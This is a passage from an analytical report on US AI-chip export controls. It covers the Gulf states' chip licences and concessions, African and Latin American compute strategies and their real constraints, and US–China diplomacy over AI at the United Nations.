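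Under the security terms, American companies would operate the data centres, according to a statement by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, quoted in The National (2025). The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) that approved Emirati organisations would work in a "Regulated Technology Environment", with physical and cybersecurity rules, regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments.

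Neither government's announcement gave a number of chips. Reuters' sources, in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, said that the UAE could be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, calculated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as The National (2025) reported. His estimate implies

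$$\frac{5 \text{ GW}}{2.5 \text{ million chips}} = 2 \text{ kW per chip}$$

so five years of imports at the reported rate would fill the campus. The first 200 megawatts, which Al Otaiba said were planned for 2026, would hold about 100,000 chips.

The Saudi announcement two days earlier set fewer conditions. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Saudi Arabia describes $600 billion of investment commitments, including $20 billion from a Saudi company, DataVolt, for data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States. It includes no requirement to match Saudi data centres with American ones and no security terms for chips. That week the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, and Nvidia said Humain's first order would be for 18,000 chips.

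### From announcements to licences

The UAE did not get its chips immediately. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to complete their American investments first. In September 2025, the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. Bloomberg reported in October that the department had also approved Nvidia sales to the UAE worth several billion dollars, but none to G42 itself.

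G42 and Humain had to wait until 19 November 2025, the day after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman met Trump at the White House. The Commerce Department then authorised each company to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as only one B200, or about 36,000 TPP, each company's share comes to

$$\frac{35{,}000 \times 36{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 80{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

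The diffusion rule would have allowed a whole middle country 50,000 in three years.

The crown prince raised the Saudi investment pledge to almost $1 trillion during the visit. The two governments also signed an AI memorandum that protects US technology from "foreign influence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had already said that the company would not buy Huawei equipment. But the same package included F-35 fighter aircraft, nearly 300 tanks and cooperation on nuclear power, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much of the pledge was for chips.

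The announced projects would need far more chips than were approved. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a Humain data centre with AMD and Cisco that could grow to 1 gigawatt, a 2-gigawatt cluster with the American company Luma AI, and a 500-megawatt project with Nvidia. At 2 kilowatts per chip, these would need about 1.75 million chips in total, and the November licence covered 2 per cent of that number.

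| Buyer | Announced | US approvals | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of spending, 2023 to 2029 | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s by autumn 2025 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 |
| G42 and partners | 5 GW campus, reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025, licence-free imports from July 2026 | No official count |
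| Humain | At least 3.5 GW in several projects | 35,000 GB300s in 2025 | No official count |

Humain was still adding projects a year later. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of a new project's 84 megawatts would go to an unnamed American customer. The project would hold about 42,000 chips, with only about 17,000 left for everyone else. Like the American-run data centres in Abu Dhabi, it would give the host country income and some influence, but much less computing power of its own than the full 84 megawatts.

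### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made the Gulf more dangerous for data centres. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's facilities in the UAE and Bahrain in the first days. The war also made the UAE more valuable to Washington.

On 10 July the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into one of its most favoured country groups. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three kinds of buyer in the UAE import AI chips without a licence:

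- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. The bureau also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

G42 and Core42 got their approval on the condition that they "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, or lose their automatic access and have to apply again. The bureau did not define the phrase, which could refer to ownership, headquarters or place of incorporation. Days later, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. Abu Dhabi built G42 as a national champion, and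 may have to make it an American company to keep its automatic access to chips.

The bureau justified the change partly by citing the UAE's export controls and the American export-control officer stationed there. It also cited the UAE's "key role" in the war and Emirati direct investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* treated the new status as a reward for military help.

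Even with its new status, G42 faces limits on which customers it can serve. The July rule keeps the separate restrictions on dangerous users and uses, and the bureau placed its November 2026 limit on computing for Chinese companies among them. As the two texts are written, a G42 data centre would need a licence for its chips, just as a Malaysian one would, if it rented Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide.

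### Did the UAE buy its access or earn it?

Much of what the Gulf states conceded was money and geopolitical alignment, which means siding with one great power, in this case by cutting ties with China and helping in a war. The requirement to match data centres in the UAE with ones in the United States serves the American aim of keeping computing capacity growing at home, but it does not stop chips in Abu Dhabi from reaching China. Investment in an American aluminium smelter, which the White House listed among the UAE deals, does not make chips more secure either.

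The bureau's figure of over $1 trillion in Emirati investment probably includes pledges or holdings other than direct investment, since the White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at only $35 billion in 2023, three years earlier. If the bureau treated pledges as a reason to relax a security control, other governments could reasonably conclude that the United States would relax the control in exchange for money.

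Freifeld (2026) notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in its new group that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the change would end arguments within the administration over licences for companies like G42. Those licences had been contentious partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers, and the arguments over them were also a check on G42.

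Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, raised the more serious objection that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A payment to a president's family business is a conflict of interest that auditing a data centre cannot resolve. Foreign governments have good reason to notice it, although her claim does not show that the purchase influenced the rule.

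The defence is that the UAE earned its access with safeguards that others could adopt. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, made a version of this argument in Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. G42 dropped its Chinese partners before it was promised large numbers of chips. American companies will run much of the computing, so US authorities can demand their records, and both governments take part in the audits. Few private data centre operators elsewhere have accepted this much oversight. US officials can also enforce these terms by stopping future shipments, which matters to a country that plans to keep buying chips for a decade.

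Timing helps separate the two explanations. If safeguards earned access, access should have widened when the safeguards improved. That fits 2024, when G42 cut its Chinese ties and Microsoft invested, but it fits the later steps less well. Lutnick reportedly attributed the 2025 delay to investments the Emiratis had yet to complete, and in July 2026 the most obvious change since the previous November was the war. G42's promised conversion into an American company could count as a new safeguard, but the bureau granted access nine months before the conversion was due.

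The security safeguards may be real even if the Gulf states also made other concessions. But other countries cannot tell which concessions mattered. The UAE's security agreements are mostly unpublished, so a Malaysian minister cannot adopt the same terms and ask for the same treatment.

The July rule contains one procedure that others could use as a model. Any company in the UAE can ask to join the approved list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, considering the applicant's ability to comply and its record. The November rule did not create a similar list for companies in the five newly listed countries.

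The Gulf governments' satisfaction is weak evidence of whether they think the controls are fair. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, a report for Gulf News, presented the July change as a boost to the UAE's role as a global AI hub. A country that has won an exemption has an interest in praising the system, and it still depends on American suppliers. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, described the region in November as having bet heavily on Nvidia just as the company fell into turmoil.

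### A coalition and a sales programme

The United States also offers ways to align with it that require less, such as joining Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. According to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026), the governments that signed its declaration in December 2025 were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) reports that by June the coalition had 24 members and 35 countries had signed a broader statement on AI.

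Coalition members have taken on few firm obligations. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten governments, including India and the United States, signed a San Francisco Declaration in November, agreeing to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task. The declaration sets up five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The number of signatories was less than half the coalition's membership in June, which suggests that even these terms were more than some members wanted, or that they needed more time.

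Membership does not guarantee chips. Singapore was a founder, and eleven months later the United States put it on the list of diversion risks. A government deciding whether to join would have to weigh the possible harm to its relations with China against a benefit that Washington has not promised.

Poorer members can get some help. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the coalition, described a $50 million aid package for Panama to introduce an AI logistics platform. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also reports a proposed $250 million fund, though it is unclear who would pay for it. At $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the whole fund would buy only 5,000 chips.

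In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, AI models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. If officials select a package, its sellers can seek support from US agencies, including loans and loan guarantees from the Export-Import Bank. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced an initiative to include partner countries' own companies in the packages.

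One of the programme's stated purposes is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, so it also rewards alignment, though here a buyer shows alignment by choosing American products. For a government short of money, this is a better offer than the one the Gulf states received, because American agencies would lend it money, whereas the UAE had to promise money of its own. But the packages must still comply with export controls, so a Brazilian company would need a licence for its chips even if a US agency financed them.

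### Could a poorer country pay the same price?

No poorer country could match the investment. The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge was about the size of Indonesia's economy in 2024, and Indonesia does not have comparable capital to invest abroad. The pledge is less of a sacrifice than its size suggests, because the Emirati funds would own what they bought and hope to profit from it.

The requirement to match data centres at least varies with what a country wants. Suppose Indonesia built a national research centre with 5,000 B200s, which would draw about 10 megawatts. Large AI data centres cost very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, so this one would cost

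$$0.01 \text{ GW} \times \$50 \text{ billion per GW} = \$500 \text{ million}$$

and matching it in the United States would cost as much again. Jakarta might be able to raise the money, but a finance minister would find it hard to explain why half of a programme for Indonesian scientists should go to a building in Ohio.

Military help is even harder for other countries to copy, because few of them are next to a war in which Washington wants their support. Giving up Chinese equipment would be easier if the condition applied only to the company receiving the chips, as it did with G42, but much harder if Washington extended it to telephone networks.

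Audits and inspections are the concessions that most countries could match. Even a small data centre needs secure buildings and trained staff, but neighbouring states could reduce these fixed costs by sharing inspectors or putting their chips in one well-guarded site. Singapore is the best test of whether such checks are enough, because it has offered to facilitate American checks and belongs to Pax Silica but has not made a trillion-dollar pledge. If its companies get a list like the Emirati one, other governments will have a model they can realistically follow.

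## What do African and Latin American AI strategies ask for, and are export controls what stops them?

The African Union wants more data centres, steadier electricity, trained people and the money to pay for them. Neither its AI strategy nor the declaration that African governments signed in Kigali nine months later mentions export controls. In most of Africa and Latin America, a local company can buy advanced chips without a US licence, but it usually cannot afford them or would have too few customers to keep them in use. Brazil is the main exception. Its government plans to spend about R$1 billion on AI supercomputing, and since November 2026 it has probably needed a US licence to buy the chips.

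### What African governments want

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, covers 2025 to 2030. It reports that Africa had 1.8 per cent of the world's larger data centres in 2023, and that existing data centres met about a tenth of the continent's demand. Power cuts are so common that many data centres use generators as their main supply. The strategy lists the lack of powerful computers as one of the main barriers to training large models, but it describes the workforce's limited knowledge of AI as the biggest barrier to adopting it.

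The African Union is vague about computing. It wants member states to invest in computers and cloud services, but sets no target for chips and no budget. Most of its specific proposals for infrastructure are studies of what is needed and forums to interest investors. It is clearer about ownership, saying that African governments and companies should provide most of the investment, to ensure "sovereign AI capabilities", with foreign partners adding money and expertise. Its worries about outside control mainly concern technology companies, a handful of which already hold most of the data on Africa's population.

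In July 2024 the African Union had little reason to discuss US chip controls, because few African countries needed US licences for AI chips. The exceptions were Egypt, which was on the missile-technology list, and countries under arms embargoes, such as Sudan and Libya, which faced a near-ban.

The Kigali declaration is a better test because Washington had published its worldwide quotas three months before it was signed, and exporters had six weeks left to prepare for them. Officials from 52 African countries signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which AI Expo Africa has republished in full, on 4 April 2025. They did not mention the quotas. They promised "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region of the continent, affordable high-performance computing for universities, research centres and start-ups, and regional data centres joined by a fast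 network. They also promised to favour African suppliers in public purchasing and to set up a $60 billion fund from public, private and charitable sources.

Their silence does not show that they accepted the quotas. Fifty-two governments had to agree on the text and hoped it would attract foreign investors, so it was an awkward place to criticise the United States. But governments that expected an American limit to stop them from building data centres would have had good reason to mention it in a document on that subject.

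National plans concentrate on the same shortages. Kenya's strategy of March 2025 focuses on digital infrastructure, data and research. Nigeria's strategy calls for affordable high-performance computing and for AI clusters that run on clean energy. Egypt's second strategy, published in January 2025, aims for 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 AI companies by 2030. Of the three countries, only Egypt had companies that needed American licences, but its best-known targets are for people and firms.

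### Two Latin American plans

Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 is more ambitious. It budgets R$23 billion and aims for one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, which would go to the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), a public research centre near Rio de Janeiro. The government says the machine would make Brazil less dependent on foreign infrastructure.

Chile has mostly tried to attract other people's data centres. Its AI policy, updated in 2024, lists computing infrastructure among the conditions for AI, along with talent and data. A separate national plan is meant to make data centres easier to approve. Chile's national AI centre also leads Latam-GPT, a language model for the region. The first version cost about $550,000, and its developers trained it on computing rented from Amazon. For later versions they turned to the University of Tarapacá in northern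 Chile, which has a cluster of 96 Nvidia H200 chips.

### Counting the places that have AI chips

Much of the evidence on where AI compute is located comes from a small group of researchers, most of them at Oxford. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), the first census, covered six large cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. In October 2023 the researchers listed all 187 of the providers' cloud regions (groups of linked data centres in one area) and used the providers' websites and customer pages to find out which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each.

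They found at least one of the chips in 101 regions across 30 countries. They called countries with chips suited to training AI models the "Compute North", countries with only older chips, more useful for running finished models, the "Compute South", and countries with no AI chips in the public cloud a "Compute Desert". South Africa was the only African country with AI chips to rent. In Latin America, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru had them. All six countries had only the V100, a chip from 2017.

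The same researchers repeated the exercise with nine providers, adding three European ones. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) estimates that the nine have about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was now the only country in South America with any, and South Africa was still the only one in Africa. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

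The main weakness of both censuses is that they count places, not chips, so a region with a few dozen old processors counts the same as one with tens of thousands of new ones. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought American regions probably had more chips of any given type, so the real gap is probably wider than the count suggests. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has since automated the method and sorts chips by what they can do, but according to its *AI compute*, the data still cannot show how many chips a provider has installed.

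The censuses also leave out private clusters, smaller local clouds and government-owned computers. Most of the machines that African and Latin American strategies call for would be of these kinds. The censuses would not count Chile's university cluster, for example, or an African company's data centre.

A country with no AI chips on the map still has some access to AI. The Decoder describes more than 150 nations as having virtually no access to the computing needed to train modern models, but the census records where chips are, not who may rent them. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) finds that more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam.

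Data on capacity show a similar pattern to data on locations. The World Bank's *Compute* reports that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's capacity, measured in megawatts, in data centres that rent space to several customers. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. Middle-income countries other than China and India have nearly half the world's people but only 1 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 leading supercomputers.

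### The gap is older than the controls

The first census was taken in October 2023, when the United States had not yet extended its chip controls much beyond China and had never applied them to Brazil, Kenya or South Africa. One African country already had AI chips to rent, and Latin America had only old ones. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that export controls cannot explain the older chips outside China. They suggest that Nvidia's newest products reach American data centres first, and that early demand there led to large clusters, which then became cheaper to expand than building new ones elsewhere.

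Export controls may explain one change since then. Argentina, Chile and Peru had regions with V100s in 2023 but none in the 2025 count. The researchers may have changed what they counted, or a provider may have retired old chips. The regions in Argentina and Peru appear to have been Huawei's, and Huawei has been on the US trade blacklist since 2019. If Huawei retired its V100s there, it could not lawfully have replaced them with newer Nvidia chips. US rules would then have kept the only large provider in Lima from upgrading, even though Peru itself faced no restriction. This is a guess about two small markets, but it shows how controls aimed at China can affect a country that is on no US list.

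### Which limit comes first?

A country can have only as much working compute as its tightest limit allows:

$$C = \min(C_{\text{money}},\ C_{\text{power}},\ C_{\text{demand}},\ C_{\text{permission}})$$

Each term is the number of chips that the country could pay for, run, find users for, or import under American rules. A limit binds if lifting it alone would increase $C$. If Kenya can afford 2,000 chips and is allowed to import 50,000, raising the quota to a million would not increase $C$.

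The largest known African-led project belongs to Cassava, a technology group founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* lists Cassava's plans to expand African compute among the ambitious announcements at the Kigali summit. Cassava planned to begin with about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and to install a total of roughly 12,000 across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over several years. By comparison, the 2025 quota was about 50,000 H100s per middle country.

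| Project | Chips | In H100s | Share of one country's quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tarapacá, Chile | 96 H200s | 96 | 0.2% |
| Cassava's first site, South Africa | about 3,000 | 3,000, if all are H100s | 6% |
| LNCC supercomputer, Brazil | about 3,500 B200s (estimate) | about 7,900 | 16% |
| Microsoft and G42 at Olkaria, Kenya, first phase | as many as 100 megawatts could run | up to 71,000 | 142% |

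The Brazilian estimate divides R$1 billion, or about $173 million, by $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking. The Kenyan figure comes from a $1 billion plan for a geothermal-powered data centre that Microsoft and G42 announced in May 2024. It is an upper bound because much of the data centre would presumably do ordinary cloud work.

Only Chile's cluster would have been small enough for the 2025 rule's exemption of about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year. Cassava and the LNCC would both have had to deal with the rule, so the claim that African and Latin American buyers would never have noticed it is too strong. But neither would have come close to filling a national quota. Even if Cassava's 12,000 chips were all B200s, they would equal about 27,000 H100s, while the five countries' quotas totaled 250,000.

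Filling one country's quota would have cost about $2.5 billion in hardware, or 7 to 8 per cent of the Kenyan government's annual spending. The $60 billion that the Kigali signatories hope to raise would buy 1.2 million H100s if they spent it on nothing else. The 40 or so African countries in the middle group could together have imported about 2 million H100s.

### Why an African data centre costs more to run

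Kenya, at least, would find it easier to power a full quota of chips than to pay for them. Fifty thousand H100s need about 70 megawatts, or roughly 3 per cent of the country's peak demand. The World Bank's *Data as a Commodity* lists energy among the advantages that Kenya and Brazil offer cloud companies. Nigeria would find it much harder to power the chips, because its grid supplies only about 5,000 megawatts to more than 220 million people and collapses several times a year.

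A rough calculation for one H100 shows how the other costs compare. Suppose the chip and its share of equipment cost $50,000, last five years and draw 1.4 kilowatts continuously. One operator borrows at 5 per cent, pays 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour and has paying customers for 70 per cent of the hours. The other borrows at 15 per cent, pays 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and has paying customers for 30 per cent of the hours.

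| Yearly cost of one H100 | Cheap finance, steady demand | Expensive finance, thin demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Interest in the first year | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Electricity | about $1,230 | about $2,450 |
| Total | about $13,730 | about $19,950 |
| Cost per hour of paid use | $2.24 | $7.59 |

The second operator has to charge more than three times as much as the first to break even. Doubling the price of electricity adds only about $1,200 a year, and tripling the interest rate adds $5,000. Idle hours have the largest effect. If the second operator could raise its use to 70 per cent, its cost per hour would fall to $3.25 without any change in its loan or power bill. Both operators are invented, and actual interest rates and electricity tariffs vary widely. The calculation also leaves out staff, backup generators and import duties, which would probably widen the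 gap.

Skills shortages mainly reduce demand for chips. A hospital in Accra won't rent a chip if nobody there knows how to use one, and an engineer who can train models can often earn more abroad. World Bank economists list high entry costs, energy and digital infrastructure, limited local demand, uncertain regulation and a lack of cloud expertise among the main barriers to private investment in poorer countries. Their list does not include export licences.

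Cloud rentals also help separate the effects of poverty from those of export controls. A Kenyan or Chilean company has never needed a US licence to rent computing in Virginia or Frankfurt. Yet the World Bank estimates that in 2023 lower-middle-income countries bought only about 2 per cent of American cloud exports, and low-income countries bought almost none. If permission to import chips were the main obstacle, companies in these countries should be renting heavily from abroad. The figures cover all cloud services, not only AI, but they suggest that lack of money and demand holds companies back even when they don't need to import chips.

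African governments themselves create some of the obstacles to renting computers abroad. The African Union notes that poor bandwidth and data-sovereignty rules, which restrict where data may go, make it hard for researchers to use these computers. There can be good reasons for such rules, but they increase the need for local machines in the places least able to afford them.

From November 2023, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia needed licences for AI chips, while Kenya and Nigeria did not. Yet by the end of 2025, the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain alone had approval for chips worth about 160,000 H100s, far more than anyone had planned for Kenya or Nigeria. Egypt needed licences while Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria didn't, but none of the four had an AI cloud region in the 2025 census. Money mattered more than licence status in these cases, although the Gulf states also had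 to make political concessions to use their money.

### Can a limit do harm before anyone reaches it?

The quotas could still have hurt countries that were far below them. A data centre is a long-term investment, and its owner will usually want room to expand. The US published quotas only up to 2027. The African Union plans to spend 2025 and 2026 on preparation, review its progress in 2027 and start its core projects in 2028, so nobody could know which rules would apply when those projects began.

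Companies building in a country also share its quota. If the first phase at Olkaria had used mostly AI chips, it could have used up Kenya's quota and left none for local companies with larger orders. Microsoft could have avoided this through vetting. Kenyan companies could also apply, but vetting would have been harder for a company with fewer lawyers and no history of dealing with the US Commerce Department. The quota might therefore have affected who owned Kenya's data centres long before it limited how many there were.

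Lenders can also react to a rule before it takes effect, as Malaysian banks did in November 2026 when they halted about half of their data centre deals. But Malaysia had many such deals under way. A quota deters less lending in countries where lenders are already unwilling to finance AI data centres.

The quotas never took effect, so there is little evidence of how they affected investment in Africa. Cassava announced its partnership with Nvidia in March 2025, when the quotas were still due to take effect. This counts against the idea that the quotas froze African projects, but only weakly, because it was one company's decision and its first site was well within South Africa's allowance.

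A country may object to its rank under the controls regardless of how many chips it wants. The 2025 rule put every African country either in the middle group or under a near-ban, and no African government had a say in the groupings. The African Union had already complained that rich countries host most discussions of AI governance, that travel to them is expensive and that Africa has few representatives there. A list drawn up in Washington fits that complaint. An official in Nairobi could reasonably resent Kenya's place on it even if no Kenyan buyer were ever denied chips. That resentment would weaken the perceived legitimacy of the controls, but the controls would still not be the reason Kenya has so few chips.

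### Why Brazil's case changed

Until November 2026 Brazil was limited mainly by money. According to Queiroz, the planned investment at the LNCC is about R$1 billion, and its performance requirements could need thousands of AI chips. On the estimate above, R$1 billion would buy the equivalent of about 7,900 H100s. In November 2025 the fifth most powerful machine on the TOP500 list, the standard ranking of supercomputers, was Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 H100s. Rankings depend on more than the number of chips, and they change every six months, but whatever the US decides about export controls, R$1 billion is unlikely to buy a place in the top five.

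The 2025 quota would have allowed Brazil six times what the LNCC seems able to afford. Under case-by-case licensing, any one order can be refused, so Brazil can now have the money, electricity and users for a machine and still not get it.

Waiting for a licence can also raise the price. Companies bidding for the LNCC contract will have to decide who pays if the licence is late, and may charge more to cover the risk. Some of the budget would then go towards covering uncertainty about the licence, so licensing and funding would not be separate limits.

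For many Brazilian scientists, renting computing from an American-owned data centre in Brazil would be a good substitute, and perhaps a quicker one. But the government's plan is meant to provide computing that Brazil controls, and renting would not do that.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate sovereignty over compute into three levels: whether the data centre is on a country's territory, whether a domestic company owns it, and whether a domestic company supplies its chips. Territory alone has some value. Lehdonvirta told TIME that a government can enforce compliance with its laws when the infrastructure is on its own soil. But an American owner also answers to American law. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a study of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, estimates that US companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. It describes those operators as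 a second lever for Washington alongside export controls.

The November rule barely affects Brazil's first level but makes the second harder to reach. Most African countries are in a similar position for a different reason, since the companies that can afford to build large data centres there are usually foreign. A Kenyan start-up that cannot borrow at 15 per cent and a Brazilian laboratory that cannot get a licence may both end up renting computing power from Microsoft. Changing US export rules would not give the start-up the cheaper credit and additional customers it needs. The laboratory mainly needs a decision on its application before its budget expires or the chips it chose are out of date.

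## How have the United States and China competed for developing countries' support at the United Nations?

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one. Both passed without a vote, and at least a third of the world's governments co-sponsored both. The rivalry has since become more open. The Trump administration opposed the UN's new AI bodies, and China founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia joined it in July 2026, four months before the United States listed them as diversion risks. This diplomacy has not entitled any developing country to advanced chips.

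### The two resolutions of 2024

The first draft of the American resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. When the Assembly adopted it on 21 March, more than 120 other states had joined the United States in backing it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA). China's resolution, the General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July. "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries get the skills, institutions and infrastructure they lack. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing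 the gap* reports that China's resolution had over 140 sponsors and American support.

| | American resolution | Chinese resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Compute | Help developing countries to use "compute resources" | Not mentioned, though it asks for wider access to "infrastructure" |
| Discrimination in business | Recognises a need for collaboration against it | Calls on the international community to provide an environment free of it |
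| Safety | Testing before release, reporting of incidents, labels on AI-made content | A general request to weigh benefits and risks |
| Human rights | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Export controls | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Owners can refuse a technology transfer if they do not agree to its terms, so neither resolution obliges the United States to license a chip. Only the American resolution mentions compute. Ten months after proposing that resolution, the Biden administration published chip quotas for most of the developing countries it had asked others to help. The two policies were compatible, since the quotas allowed far more chips than most of those countries had. But Kenya's government, which had sponsored the resolution, could fairly have asked why nobody mentioned a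 quota at the time.

China's resolution comes closest to criticising American controls in two places. Its preamble notes with concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder the development of AI. Its sixth paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Huawei could cite that paragraph against a government that bans its equipment, and a Malaysian data centre could cite it if it needs a licence and its American-owned neighbour does not.

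However, the wording is less pointed than it looks. The American resolution uses nearly the same phrase in a paragraph on the private sector. Both texts apply it only to AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy, so a government that distrusts a supplier can still exclude that supplier. A state that considers its controls lawful also has no reason to read the preamble as an accusation, which helps explain why the United States could support China's resolution. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role and, on the same occasion, attacked a proposed US rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

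Both resolutions exclude military AI, so they cannot settle the main dispute, which is over who should have chips that can train both weapons models and medical ones. Washington justifies its controls on these chips largely by what a hostile army could do with them.

### What does backing both texts show?

If 120 of the UN's 193 members backed one text and 140 the other, the number that backed both is at least

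$$120 + 140 - 193 = 67$$

and probably much higher. These governments evidently saw no conflict between an American text about safe AI and a Chinese one about access to it. Zambia sponsored the American draft and also hosted a meeting on AI capacity-building with China, which UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* records. It would be a mistake to count Zambia as belonging to either camp.

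The overlap does not show which text these governments preferred, because they could support both. Sponsoring a non-binding resolution creates no obligations, and adoption without a vote leaves no record of which governments had reservations. The overlap also does not show what they think of chip controls. China's separate resolution on peaceful uses of technology is a somewhat better guide to that, since 53 states voted against it in 2024, but it covers far more than AI.

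### The United States votes against the scientific panel

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that promised a scientific panel to assess AI's opportunities and risks, and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss AI governance. The General Assembly agreed on the details by consensus in August 2025. Neither body can regulate anything. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but still insisted on capacity-building and a meaningful part in decisions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

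American opposition became public the following month. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States spoke against the project in the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch. In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote.

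The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that would decide this century's economic and strategic competition. Two years earlier, her predecessor had told the Assembly that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

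The American objection has a reasonable basis. A panel chosen partly for geographical balance may include people who answer to their governments, and Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. But the panel only summarises research, so "overreach" is a strong word for it. The reference to competition also gives other countries little reason to agree, because most are not competing for the lead.

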